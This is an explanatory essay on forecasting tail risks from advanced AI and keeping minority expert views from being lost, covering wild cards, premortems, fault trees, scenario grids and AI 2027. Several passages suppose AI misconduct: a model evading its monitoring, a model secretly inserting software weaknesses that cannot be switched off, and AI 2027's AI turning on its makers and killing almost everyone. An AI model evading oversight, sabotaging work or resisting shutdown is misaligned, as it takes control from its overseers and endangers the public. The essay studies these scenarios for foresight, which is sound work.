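# Eliciting tail scenarios of advanced AI and handling minority views in expert forecasts

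## What is a tail scenario, and how does a minority view get lost?

A tail scenario describes events that most experts think are unlikely but that would have very large consequences. The name comes from statistics, where the tails of a distribution are its thin ends. The usual examples for advanced AI are a system that escapes human control, an AI-assisted biological attack that kills millions, or a small group that uses AI to take lasting political power. Governments and research groups ask experts to imagine such scenarios and estimate their probabilities, then combine the answers into a shared forecast.

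A minority view is a judgement that only a small part of a panel holds and that lies far from where most of the panel stands. It can be more pessimistic or more optimistic than the majority's, and a view that is typical in one group can be a minority view in another. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event. Before the event, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power was about 50%. AI researchers answering nearly the same question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, an estimate that would have been a minority view in that audience.

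### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario is a story about how events unfold, whereas a forecast is a probability for a defined event. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios. In the most extreme, "Take-Off", AI outperforms expert humans at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030, systems that do not act as their makers intended pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety because they are racing one another. The office attaches no likelihood to any of the five and states that they are not predictions. Officials are supposed to test a policy against each story to find where it would fail, and even an improbable story can serve that purpose. The OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* likewise explains that most methods of judgemental forecasting aim at a likely outcome, while any single scenario may have a low probability.

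Stories are useful because they can cover what trend lines leave out. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), the Government Office for Science points out that most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume that the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable as the horizon lengthens and the system changes. It pictures the future as a cone that widens with distance from the present. Tail scenarios lie near the cone's edge.

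A forecast needs tighter wording, because somebody must be able to check it later. The Forecasting Research Institute has run a repeated survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the wave from May and June 2026, in which a global catastrophe meant the death, within five years, of more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of that period. Resolution is the later determination of whether a forecast event happened, which allows the forecast to be scored, and it can be strict. In the same wave, the institute also asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this as restricting an initial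 release, because Anthropic had already released the models. The forecast therefore stayed open, although a story about governments cutting off access to powerful models would have been broadly right.

Scenarios and probability estimates work best together. The scenarios need to come first, because nobody can estimate the probability of a danger that hasn't been described. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) treat scenario analysis as a way to identify risks and techniques such as Delphi as a way to estimate how likely they are. Delphi is a survey in repeated anonymous rounds, in which experts see a summary of the panel's answers and may revise their own. Readers can mistake scenarios for predictions, and guidance from DPMC, the New Zealand prime minister's department, lists this as a limitation of scenarios.

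### Why an improbable catastrophe can dominate a decision

Risk managers commonly define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. The median expert in the 2026 LEAP wave gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the same panel's median was 1% by 2050 if AI progress is slow. Take each event at its minimum size, count only deaths, and assume a world of eight billion people:

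- smaller event: 0.62 × 50 = 31 expected deaths
- catastrophe: 0.01 × 800,000,000 = 8 million expected deaths

The comparison is crude because the smaller event could turn out far worse than its threshold. But the gap is so wide that the catastrophe has the larger expected harm even if its probability is a thousand times lower.

This arithmetic is also why dissent about small probabilities deserves attention. An expert who says 0.1% implies 800,000 expected deaths, while one who says 10% implies 80 million. Answers of 0.1% and 1% are hard to tell apart on a chart that runs from 0 to 100%, although 1% implies ten times the harm.

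A standing objection to this reasoning is that if severity can outweigh almost any improbability, whoever describes the largest disaster controls the decision. A claimed one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone still comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and no one can check that probability. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, offers an alternative to multiplying probability by severity. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan or another attack like that of September 11 without first agreeing on its probability. They ask whether the event is plausible, whether it would matter, and whether anyone has prepared for it. This approach reduces the reliance on a numerical probability, but it still depends on a judgement of what is plausible, and a panel can split on that too.

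### Why anyone asks experts

Analysts can estimate the risk of road deaths from the frequency of past cases, and the record of cybercrime can at least anchor an estimate. Advanced AI has no long series of comparable events, so analysts have to use judgement instead. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for drawing scenarios, reasons or probabilities from people with relevant knowledge. Environmental health researchers have long relied on it, and *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* defends it as one of the few options when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

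The missing record also makes it hard to know which forecasters to believe. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, so that about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% occurs. Calibration is hard to check for rare events, even when there are past cases. If a disaster had a 1% chance in each of a hundred comparable situations, there would still be a 37% chance of seeing none. If the chance were 0.1% each time, that figure would be 90%. A hundred cases without a disaster would therefore do little to show which of two forecasters was right, even if their estimates differed by a factor of ten. AI has far fewer than a hundred such cases. Sarma and colleagues note that, as of early 2026, no forecast of artificial general intelligence (which they define as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level) had resolved. They also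 cite an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its large surveys of AI researchers says the answers are probably not reliable forecasts, but gives two reasons to collect them. First, people had often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys showed this was false. Second, every policy depends on some guess about the future, whether or not anyone writes it down. These are good reasons to ask researchers for estimates, but they don't show that the estimates are accurate.

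Some organisers add superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments on world events. Superforecasters lack the technical knowledge of AI researchers, who lack a forecasting track record. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding whether technical knowledge or a track record matters more.

### Where a view drops out

Between an expert's private opinion and a minister's briefing note there are several points at which the opinion can vanish.

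A minority view can get lost if nobody who holds it is on the panel. Organisers choose whom to invite from contact lists and by reputation, and many of the people they invite decline. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, researchers who had done their undergraduate study in Asia responded at 84% of the usual rate, and among those who responded, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment was higher.

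Experts on a panel may never be asked the right question. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of 24 risks, including harm to AI systems themselves. The severity scale listed ten areas of harm, but none had a place for an AI system as the victim. Several experts said their ratings of that risk reflected confusion about the framing. Saeri and colleagues therefore left it out of their charts and warned readers not to take the low scores as a verdict.

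A minority view can also get lost when an expert understands the question but keeps her view to herself, out of concern for her employer or her reputation, or because she assumes everyone else has already thought of it. For example, an engineer who has watched a model evade its monitoring in an internal test might keep quiet at a workshop because describing the test would breach a confidentiality agreement. This silence leaves no data, so no one knows how common it is.

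Other experts state their view and then give way to the majority. A panellist might put 30% on humans losing control of AI, see a histogram of her colleagues' answers clustered below 5%, and move to 10% although nobody has answered her argument. If a colleague had found a flaw in the argument, she would have had a good reason to make the same change, but a spreadsheet of the estimates would look identical in both cases. Some procedures try to reduce the pressure to conform. In the one described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts estimate, discuss their disagreements and estimate again, and they don't have to agree or even change their answers.

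A view that survives all this can still be lost in aggregation, which is any rule or process that turns many experts' judgements into one. Suppose nineteen experts say 1% and a twentieth says 40%. The median is 1%, the same as if the twentieth had also said 1%. The mean is 2.95%, which reflects the dissent but matches nobody's opinion. The same pattern appeared in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the median was 5% but the mean was 16.2% because a group of respondents gave much higher answers.

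Finally, minority views can get lost in the write-up. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave the survey's mean as 5%, but that was the median. High answers pulled the mean up to about three times that figure, and the error hid their effect from readers. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two industrial chemicals, notes that expert opinion is often more diverse than official consensus documents report.

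A minority view is harder to recover if it is lost before the answers are combined. A reader who distrusts a median can go back to the individual answers if the organisers have published them, but no formula can supply the views of an expert who didn't take part or the answers to a question nobody asked.

### The opposite error

Organisers should not protect every outlier, because some are mistakes. If the expert who entered 40% in the earlier example of twenty experts had meant 0.4%, the true mean would be 0.97%, and the slip would have roughly tripled the panel's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. Respondents unused to probabilities may make similar errors without mistyping. AI Impacts discusses the concern that people who write 5% sometimes mean a chance closer to 0.01%.

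Experts sometimes answer carelessly in real exercises. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimated how much AI would help criminals who attack smaller firms with ransomware. One expert seems to have overlooked the baseline and gave a number three times lower. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task under one risk factor, although the tasks differed in difficulty and the other experts expected an AI that could do the harder ones to help attackers more.

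Outliers can also be strategic. On prediction markets, people bet on events and the price serves as a probability. Sarma and colleagues warn that participants with a stake in AI companies may try to move prices to shape the public story about when powerful AI will arrive, and that prices on thinly traded long-range questions are especially easy to move. A panel that gives extra weight to extreme answers similarly gives an activist a reason to say 90% and an AI company's employee a reason to say zero.

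Finally, a view that is rare among experts can be common on the panel. Saeri and colleagues caution that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than others in their field. If so, extra protection for alarmed views would amplify a group that is already over-represented, and the minority view that needs protection might be that of the less worried experts.

It is a mistake to suppress an outlier who knew something, and also to overweight one who did not. With ordinary forecasts, the outcome eventually shows which mistake was made, but with a catastrophe it comes too late to help. Until then, we can learn very little from the estimates alone. The expert who gave identical estimates may have been just filling in boxes, or may have had a considered theory that task difficulty does not matter to criminals. We could distinguish these only by knowing the reasons behind the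 estimates.

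## How can experts be led to describe futures they think unlikely?

An expert who thinks an event very unlikely has little reason to describe it. She has probably never worked out how it would happen, and raising it in a meeting may make her look foolish. Organisers can instead ask experts to suppose that the event happens, which they can do without believing it will. In a wild-card exercise, organisers ask what would follow if an improbable event occurred. In a premortem, they announce that a failure has already occurred and ask what caused it.

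### Wild cards, black swans and weak signals

In futures studies, a wild card is a surprising, high-impact event that people judge unlikely and invent to study its consequences. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* (Bengston, 2023) traces the name to card games, where a wild card turns up rarely but can change the outcome. Three forecasting organisations from France, Denmark and the United States introduced the concept in 1992, mainly for businesses, and the futurist John Petersen later extended it to other areas.

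Writers disagree about what counts as a wild card. Hauptman and Steinmüller (2018), in *Surprising Scenarios. Imagination as a Dimension of Foresight*, require that most people currently see the event as unlikely. An event that specialists expect can therefore still be a wild card for ministers, as a pandemic was before Covid-19. According to Bengston, the futurist Elina Hiltunen does not require low probability, only that the event be momentous and unfold quickly. Sandro Mendonça and colleagues stress the power to disrupt whole systems, and give the September 11 attacks as an example.

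The statistician Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" for an extreme event that nobody could foresee and that people afterwards explain as if it had been predictable. Hauptman and Steinmüller distinguish black swans, which nobody thinks of until they occur, from wild cards, which somebody has to think of before a panel can discuss them. Bengston instead treats black swans as the most extreme type of wild card, which he calls "over the horizon". He classes pandemics as "in plain sight" because specialists expect them, and the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 as "on the horizon" because its few warning signs were mixed in with thousands of irrelevant ones. Under either definition, no exercise can list true black swans, and Bengston mainly advises preparing for them by building systems that can absorb shocks of any kind. The best-known AI catastrophe scenarios are not black swans, since researchers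 have written about them for years.

A weak signal is a small change in the present that may hint at a coming wild card, if somebody notices it and interprets it correctly. The destruction of tropical forest, for example, may be an early sign of new infectious diseases. Interpreting signals correctly is the hard part. Hauptman and Steinmüller point out that a futurist could interpret Nancy Kress's novels about people who never sleep as a satire on shrinking hours of sleep, a forecast of human evolution or a complaint about mental overload. They also suggest that a dissenting expert opinion may be a weak signal, and they criticise Delphi surveys for often deliberately disregarding controversial views. The possibility that dissent is a signal is a good reason to record it, although a dissenting opinion is as easy to misread as any other signal.

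### From a shared assumption to a tested plan

Writers on wild cards mostly describe the parts of the exercise separately, but they fit together in six steps:

1. **List the shared assumptions.** Participants write down what the current plan or forecast takes for granted.
2. **Negate one of them.** The group supposes that the assumption is false, however odd that seems.
3. **Describe the resulting event.** The description says what happens, where and to whom.
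4. **Trace the consequences.** A common tool is the futures wheel, a diagram with the event at the centre, its direct (first-order) consequences around it, and their own (second-order) consequences further out. Covid-19 cost many families in developing countries their income, for example, and this in turn led to more child marriages.
5. **Name early signs.** The group asks what people would notice beforehand if the event were becoming more likely.
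6. **Test a plan against the event.** Dannemand Andersen, Bevolo and Ilevbare (2023), in *Technology Foresight for Public Funding of Innovation*, call this stress testing: planners compare the assumptions behind a strategy with several distinct scenarios.

Suppose, for example, that a panel's list includes the assumption that a developer can withdraw a dangerous AI model within a few days. The panel negates this assumption to create a wild card in which the developer discovers the danger but cannot withdraw the model.

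The event might begin in the spring of 2031, when a company finds that its most widely used model has been adding a hidden weakness to the software it writes. The regulator orders the company to switch the model off, but reverses the order nine hours later because hospitals cannot schedule operations, a payment network has stopped and two grid operators are struggling to balance supply.

The first-order consequences are that the model keeps running under improvised supervision, criminals start looking for the weakness, and engineers find they cannot repair the affected software quickly without help from the model that wrote it. The second-order consequences are that rival developers cut their prices for hospitals and utilities, because they notice that a model too deeply embedded to switch off is safe from the regulator, and that insurers begin to refuse cover to firms with no fallback. The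 insurers' refusal would be a benefit, since more firms would then keep a fallback.

Early signs could include hospitals that stop training staff in manual procedures, contracts that don't mention a substitute system, and short outages that take longer and longer to recover from. Anyone can look for these without first deciding how likely the event is.

Finally, the panel tests a draft law against the scenario. The law lets the regulator suspend a dangerous model within 72 hours, but it fails here because the regulator would not dare to use that power. Planners could add a yearly drill in which essential services run for a day without the model. The drill would also help in an ordinary outage, so it may be worth paying for even if the wild card never happens.

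The tracing step can produce a lot of material. Bengston and two colleagues used a futures wheel to study abrupt climate change and collected more than two hundred consequences, some of which were wild cards themselves. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks* (2026), Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues applied the same tool to four uses of AI, from chatbot companions to a still conceptual "Death App" for end-of-life guidance. They ran participants simulated by language models 30 times for each use. The runs produced 86 to 110 consequences per use, which the researchers condensed into 27 to 47 distinct risks. They also held futures-wheel sessions with 42 experts and 42 laypeople. The experts named fewer risks than the AI agents, and their risks were typically less systemic (less likely to spread through society), but raters judged them more probable.

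A wild-card exercise has to overcome this tendency to favour probable futures, and language models now offer an easy way to lengthen the list of wild cards. But the raters judged the risks only on paper, so their scores cannot show whether the agents' more sweeping consequences were insights or padding.

Hauptman and Steinmüller argue that wild cards as a group will largely shape the future because there are so many of them, but concede that no organisation can prepare for them all. If a panel lists 100 independent events that each have a 1% chance of happening in the next decade, the chance that at least one will happen is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This is a better argument for general readiness than for preparing against any particular event on the list.

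Petersen ranked wild cards with what he called the Arlington Impact Index. Experts score seven factors, including how soon the event would come, how far its effects would reach and how fast change would follow. Probability is not one of the factors, so the index ranks wild cards by how much they would matter if they happened. A European Union project called iKNOW collected over a thousand wild cards and weak signals, and asked experts to rate 60 of the wild cards in a similar way. The experts generally thought policymakers were very poorly prepared, even for events they considered important.

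### Explaining a failure that has already happened

A wild-card exercise works forward from an event to its effects, whereas in prospective hindsight people imagine that an event has already happened and explain how it came about. The premortem applies prospective hindsight to plans. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a version in which the leader briefs the team on the plan and then tells them it has failed spectacularly. Each person spends a few minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially those they would normally consider impolitic to mention. Starting with the project manager, they take turns reading out one new reason each until all have been recorded. The manager then uses the list to strengthen the plan.

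In a premortem, a person who raises a problem is answering the question she was asked, whereas ordinarily she would be criticising the plan. Klein describes a project to supply software to military planners of air campaigns. One team member, who had sat silently through a long opening meeting, pointed out during the premortem that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut, which they too had been reluctant to mention.

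An organiser could adapt this for AI by telling a panel that it is 2035 and an AI system has escaped its developers' control, then asking them to explain how it happened. An expert who puts the chance at 0.1% can answer as fully as one who puts it at 30%.

The usual evidence for prospective hindsight is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. According to *The premortem*, an online chapter about the technique, people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so the extra ones may have been bad, and they did not measure the accuracy of forecasts. Klein misreads the result when he reports that the experiment improved people's ability to correctly identify the reasons for future outcomes by 30%.

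*The premortem* describes two later experiments that are more relevant to organisers. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues had 178 university students each use one of five methods to assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 influenza. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced students' confidence in it about twice as much as listing pros and cons did. That is useful if people were overconfident, but lower confidence alone does not show better judgement.

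Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment used a better measure. They put 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into small teams and gave each team 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the answers without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that the panel considered both creative and plausible. The task came from a real project, so the panel could also check which teams had named the severe problems that the project's planners had missed, and the premortem teams did better on this too. This is the most encouraging result for premortems, though it rests on a single historical case.

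People who identify reasons a project might fail do not necessarily act on them. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their game might fail. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, but few teams simplified their designs.

### What people miss when a cause is not on the list

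Organisers often help experts by giving them a list of possible dangers. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed in *Fault Trees* (1978) how much such a list can affect the answers. They studied diagrams that sort the ways a system can fail into branches, using the example of a car that fails to start. The full diagram had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, mischief, and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

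Some of the participants received a diagram with three of the branches missing. The instructions warned them that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility. If they had allowed for the gaps, they would have moved the share of the missing branches into "all other problems". With the full diagram, for instance, students gave 19.5% to the starting system, 14.4% to ignition, 5.1% to mischief and 7.8% to everything else. Students who did not see the first three branches should therefore have given 46.8% to "all other problems". They gave it 14%. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, report the figures, including those for professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average:

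| Who saw the short list | Missing branches | Expected share for "all other problems" | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | battery, fuel, other engine problems | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same short list. Slovic and colleagues are therefore slightly harsh in calling the mechanics almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. But the groups of mechanics were small, and even they left most of the missing share out of that category.

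Slovic and colleagues favour an explanation based on availability, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A printed branch brings its examples to mind, while "all other problems" brings up almost nothing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two other possible explanations, ambiguity about the branches and the credibility of the diagram. Credibility is reasonable to consider because respondents may assume that whoever drew up the list included everything important. An AI expert could make the same assumption about a list of risks from a respected institute.

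In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car less likely to fail at all. If the same holds for AI, a panel that receives an incomplete list of routes to catastrophe may underestimate the total probability of catastrophe. An organiser can reduce this risk by asking experts for their own lists before showing them a prepared one.

Longer lists don't necessarily give more accurate totals. Fischhoff and colleagues compared each group's answers with those of people who had seen the full diagram, not with records of real breakdowns, so they showed that the answers were inconsistent but not which group was nearer the truth. A very long list of AI dangers could push the total too high.

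### Writing before talking

Klein has people write before anyone speaks, and this order also suits wild-card exercises. People who brainstorm aloud have to wait their turn and can lose ideas while they listen. *Premortem* (2020), a research poster, cites Mullen, Johnson and Salas's 1991 meta-analysis of this productivity loss in groups.

The fault-tree results suggest a further reason for experts to write down their scenarios before discussing them. The first ideas people voice in a meeting form a short list, and the others may stop looking for what is missing from it. If a famous researcher opens a workshop on AI catastrophe with cyberattacks and bioweapons, a colleague thinking about the slow loss of human control over institutions may never mention it. This is an inference, because Fischhoff and colleagues did not study group discussion, but writing first takes only a few minutes.

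Private lists also leave a record, so if an expert writes down an unusual danger but drops it once the discussion begins, the organiser can still see it and ask why she dropped it. Klein's procedure only partly protects people, because they read their reasons aloud to colleagues and sometimes to their boss. An engineer who fears for her job would be safer if the organiser collected the lists anonymously and read them out.

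Discussion is still useful because people develop one another's ideas. Hauptman and Steinmüller describe a workshop in FESTOS, a European Union project on the malicious use of new technologies, where experts discussed a future in which a hostile signal makes everyday products built with nanotechnology fall apart. One participant mentioned that such products might be sold on the black market. When the project team later reviewed the results, this remark led them to set their scenario at a flea market, where people buy old goods that the signal cannot harm.

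### When imagination turns into fiction

A sceptic will object that experts can imagine a catastrophe whenever an organiser tells them to, and that the result is fiction. Some wild cards in the iKNOW collection do resemble fiction, such as an invisibility spray sold in ordinary shops and a population-reducing lottery whose winners enjoy a period of luxury before a painless death. The project searched science fiction for ideas and invited novelists to its workshops. Hauptman and Steinmüller acknowledge this, and say that ideas from novels were of much the same quality as ideas from elsewhere.

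They argue in their defence that foresight needs controlled imagination. They ask for scenarios that are logically coherent and understandable to others. They warn writers about metaphors and adjectives that carry hidden value judgements, and recommend that a small editorial team or experts from earlier in the process review each story. Before anybody wrote a scenario, FESTOS also had experts score technologies for how easily criminals or terrorists could abuse them and how severe the threat would be.

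These checks remove some bad scenarios, but they cannot show that the remaining ones are likely, because a scenario can be coherent and still improbable. Detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. The exercise may also distort the forecast, since people tend to judge an event more probable once they can easily imagine it. Probability questions are therefore better kept for a separate session.

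The checks can also exclude too much. As Hauptman and Steinmüller admit, "plausible" often means little more than consistent with the picture of the future that people already share, including their prejudices. A panel that applies the test strictly may throw out the views it set out to find. Bengston gives an example from 1940, the year before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The future American general Matthew Ridgway wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the fleet there, but his fellow officers refused to play it, calling the attack "a possibility so improbable that it did not constitute a proper basis for maneuver".

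People retell that story because Ridgway was right. Officers have presumably also rejected many war games about attacks that never came, and nobody remembers those. So reviewers need a better reason to reject a scenario than that it seems strange, and its author can't defend it just by citing Pearl Harbor. It helps if reviewers have to say which step would fail. For example, a reviewer of the scenario about the model that nobody can switch off might object that grid operators always keep a manual fallback, which the panel can check by phoning a few of them.

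## What do scenario grids, written scenarios and role-play games bring out about AI?

A wild-card exercise changes one assumption and traces what follows. Researchers who study advanced AI have also used grids of possible conditions to vary many assumptions at once, written scenarios to follow a story over several years, and role-play games to see how rival governments and companies would react to each other.

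### Grids that list every combination

General morphological analysis is a method for listing every future that a chosen set of conditions allows. Analysts pick the dimensions along which the future could vary and give each one a few possible states. They list every combination of one state from each dimension, check which pairs of states are inconsistent, and delete the combinations that contain such a pair. They can then build scenarios from the remaining combinations.

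A small grid for AI might look like this:

| Dimension | Possible states |
|---|---|
| Pace of progress | stalls, steady, sudden |
| Leading developers | one, a few, many |
| Limits on development | none, national, worldwide treaty |
| Main danger | misuse, accidents, escape from control |

A grid with four dimensions and three states in each has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Suppose the analysts decide that AI cannot escape human control if progress stalls. That pair of states occurs in 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, because the other two dimensions can each take any of three states. Removing them leaves 72. If the analysts also decide that a worldwide treaty cannot coexist with many leading developers, they remove only eight more, because one of the nine combinations with that pair also contains the first pair and is already gone. This leaves 64.

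The list includes unusual futures that nobody had to propose. One of the 64 combines stalled progress, a single leading developer, a worldwide treaty and misuse as the main danger. Few people would think of writing that scenario, but once it is listed, somebody has to ask how it could happen.

The consistency check can remove unusual futures just as easily. An expert might believe that existing systems could already escape control, so a stall would not prevent this. If her colleagues outvote her on that one pair, all nine futures she is worried about disappear.

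Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied the method to AI on a much larger scale. Their grid had 14 dimensions, including the AI's capability, the abruptness of its "takeoff" to higher capability, the type of developer and the strength of international governance. They count 47 states, but their results list 46, and their reported total of 15,116,544 combinations is based on 46. Ruling out a single pair of states can remove more than 1.6 million of these combinations.

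The three researchers, all at the US National Intelligence University, sought answers from universities, AI companies, risk analysts in defence and intelligence, and AI safety forums. They received 79 surveys on the likelihood of the states but only 42 on their impact. Respondents' comments suggested that many found the impact questions too speculative, and scientists asked about tail scenarios may object for the same reason.

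These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| State | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 67 | 86 |
| AI that seeks influence | 65 | 84 |
| Fast takeoff | 45 | 88 |
| Slow takeoff | 33 | 20 |
| Advanced AI in under 20 years | 42 | 78 |
| Advanced AI in 20 to 40 years | 66 | 59 |
| Advanced AI in over 40 years | 43 | 34 |

The likelihoods are not probabilities, since the ratings for the three mutually exclusive timelines add up to 151. *Rank the Plausibility of Each Scenario Parameter*, which appears to be the study's questionnaire, describes the survey as "not meant for forecasting".

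Kilian, Ventura and Bailey then paired the states, averaged the ratings within each pair, and used a clustering algorithm to sort the pairs into groups with similar scores. They settled on four groups and wrote a future for each:

- **Balancing Act:** Countries turn inwards, AI progresses slowly, and the main risk is misuse, especially cyberattacks.
- **Accelerating Change:** Technology companies become more powerful than states, and AI develops faster than institutions can adapt.
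- **Shadow Intelligent Networks:** Many limited AI systems become generally capable by communicating with one another, and the network may run out of control.
- **Emergence:** A state outside the West makes a sudden breakthrough during an arms race, within 20 years. This future scored as the least likely and the most harmful.

Averaging likelihoods is a serious weakness in a method for finding tail scenarios, because it makes rare combinations look ordinary. Artificial general intelligence had a likelihood of 51 and a competitive takeoff had 55, so Kilian and colleagues gave the pair 53. But two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either is alone. If these scores were probabilities of independent events, the chance of both would be 0.51 × 0.55, or about 28%.

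The study's explanation of extreme answers also matters for handling minority views. Respondents with only basic knowledge of AI safety gave widely scattered ratings, while more experienced ones stayed closer to the mean. Kilian and colleagues suggest that newcomers are drawn to extreme values and become more moderate with experience. That may be right, but people who work in a small field also pick up its shared opinions, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the ratings alone.

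The essay *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* objects more broadly to scenarios built this way, because clusters of expert forecasts describe what experts think and so can predict the future only as well as the experts can. One reader replied that clusters might be more accurate than the separate forecasts. That is possible, but nobody has checked it for these four futures.

A grid also doesn't show how developments unfold over time. Ross Gruetzemacher tried to address this in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI (2019)* (HLAI means human-level AI). His scenario mapping treats the routes to such a system as a network, in which one development can make several others possible. *Forecasting AI Progress (2020)*, a research agenda, called his work extensive but noted that little mapping of this kind was public. Gruetzemacher later helped design a role-play game.

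### From a grid to a set of stories

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, used a grid as the first step towards written scenarios. Its staff listed 25 factors and kept nine, each framed as a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster, and another was whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, the EU and China, have agreed to binding limits on AI development. The nine questions give 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers.

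The staff discarded combinations they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. Applying the four exclusions that CFG lists leaves 210 combinations. At least two of the exclusions remove futures that somebody might reasonably want to keep.

One rule discards futures without a treaty in which some developer is at least a year ahead of all its competitors but the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the leading developer is American. But if a Chinese company is a year ahead of everyone, both conditions are true as CFG words them, and the rule discards that future too.

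CFG also left out futures in which anyone can download a powerful AI model and no large-scale misuse follows. It did so "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse is more relevant to policy and the number of scenarios had to stay manageable. That is sensible for an emergency planner, but it removes an optimistic view for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

The staff grouped the surviving combinations into about ten storylines and drafted each one year by year. Twenty outside experts, none directly affiliated with the AI industry, then commented on the drafts. In the first draft, an arms race between the United States and China led to open conflict. Some feedback pointed instead to a long standoff in which both sides avoid fighting, so CFG wrote both endings. It assigned no likelihoods to the stories. Writing two endings preserves a disagreement that an average would hide, but readers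 can't tell how many experts favoured each.

### Writing one future in detail

An author who writes a single future has to decide what happens next at every step. In 2024 the forecasters Eli Lifland and Charlie Griffin held a workshop where each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence (AI that is far better than the best humans at every cognitive task). The participants then reviewed and revised their scenarios in groups of three.

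The groups used conditional questions. A participant might suppose that a colleague's scenario had come true up to stage three, then say when she would expect superintelligence, how likely humanity would be to lose power, and how likely a good future would be. A sceptic can answer these questions without accepting the scenario, and the answers help show where people disagree. If two people disagree today but would agree after stage three, they disagree about whether the first three stages will happen.

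Nearly all of the 23 people who returned a feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and participants generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Only six agreed to share their scenarios, three of them anonymously. The feedback shows that people liked the exercise, but not whether it gave them new ideas.

By then Lifland was also working on what became AI 2027, a long written scenario that the nonprofit AI Futures Project published in 2025. In the story, AI systems take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent within about a year. China steals the leading American company's model. When signs appear that the AI is working against its makers, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they race on, and in 2030 the AI uses a biological weapon to kill almost everyone. In the other they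 slow down and switch to a safer design, which works.

According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, four people wrote the scenario's content and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to be more engaging. The team drew on more than a dozen tabletop exercises and on comments from hundreds of reviewers. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and began again. They added the more hopeful ending afterwards. They also offered at least $250 to anyone who persuaded them to change the story substantially, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

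In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan (2026) that this way of writing makes a story too normal if the author always chooses the most likely next event. Suppose every month has a 3% chance of some extraordinary event. The most likely outcome for any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens, so the author always leaves such events out. Over three years, though, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about 67%. The most plausible-looking story therefore understates how strange the period will probably be.

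Lifland thinks AI 2027 probably had too few "crazy" events. He suggested that the team could have sampled more, but saw that each one would have given critics an easy target, since any particular event would be very unlikely. The same applied to details the plot needed. The team had to give the AI a specific goal, for example, and Lifland recalled that they put the chance of the one they chose at perhaps 10% or 20%.

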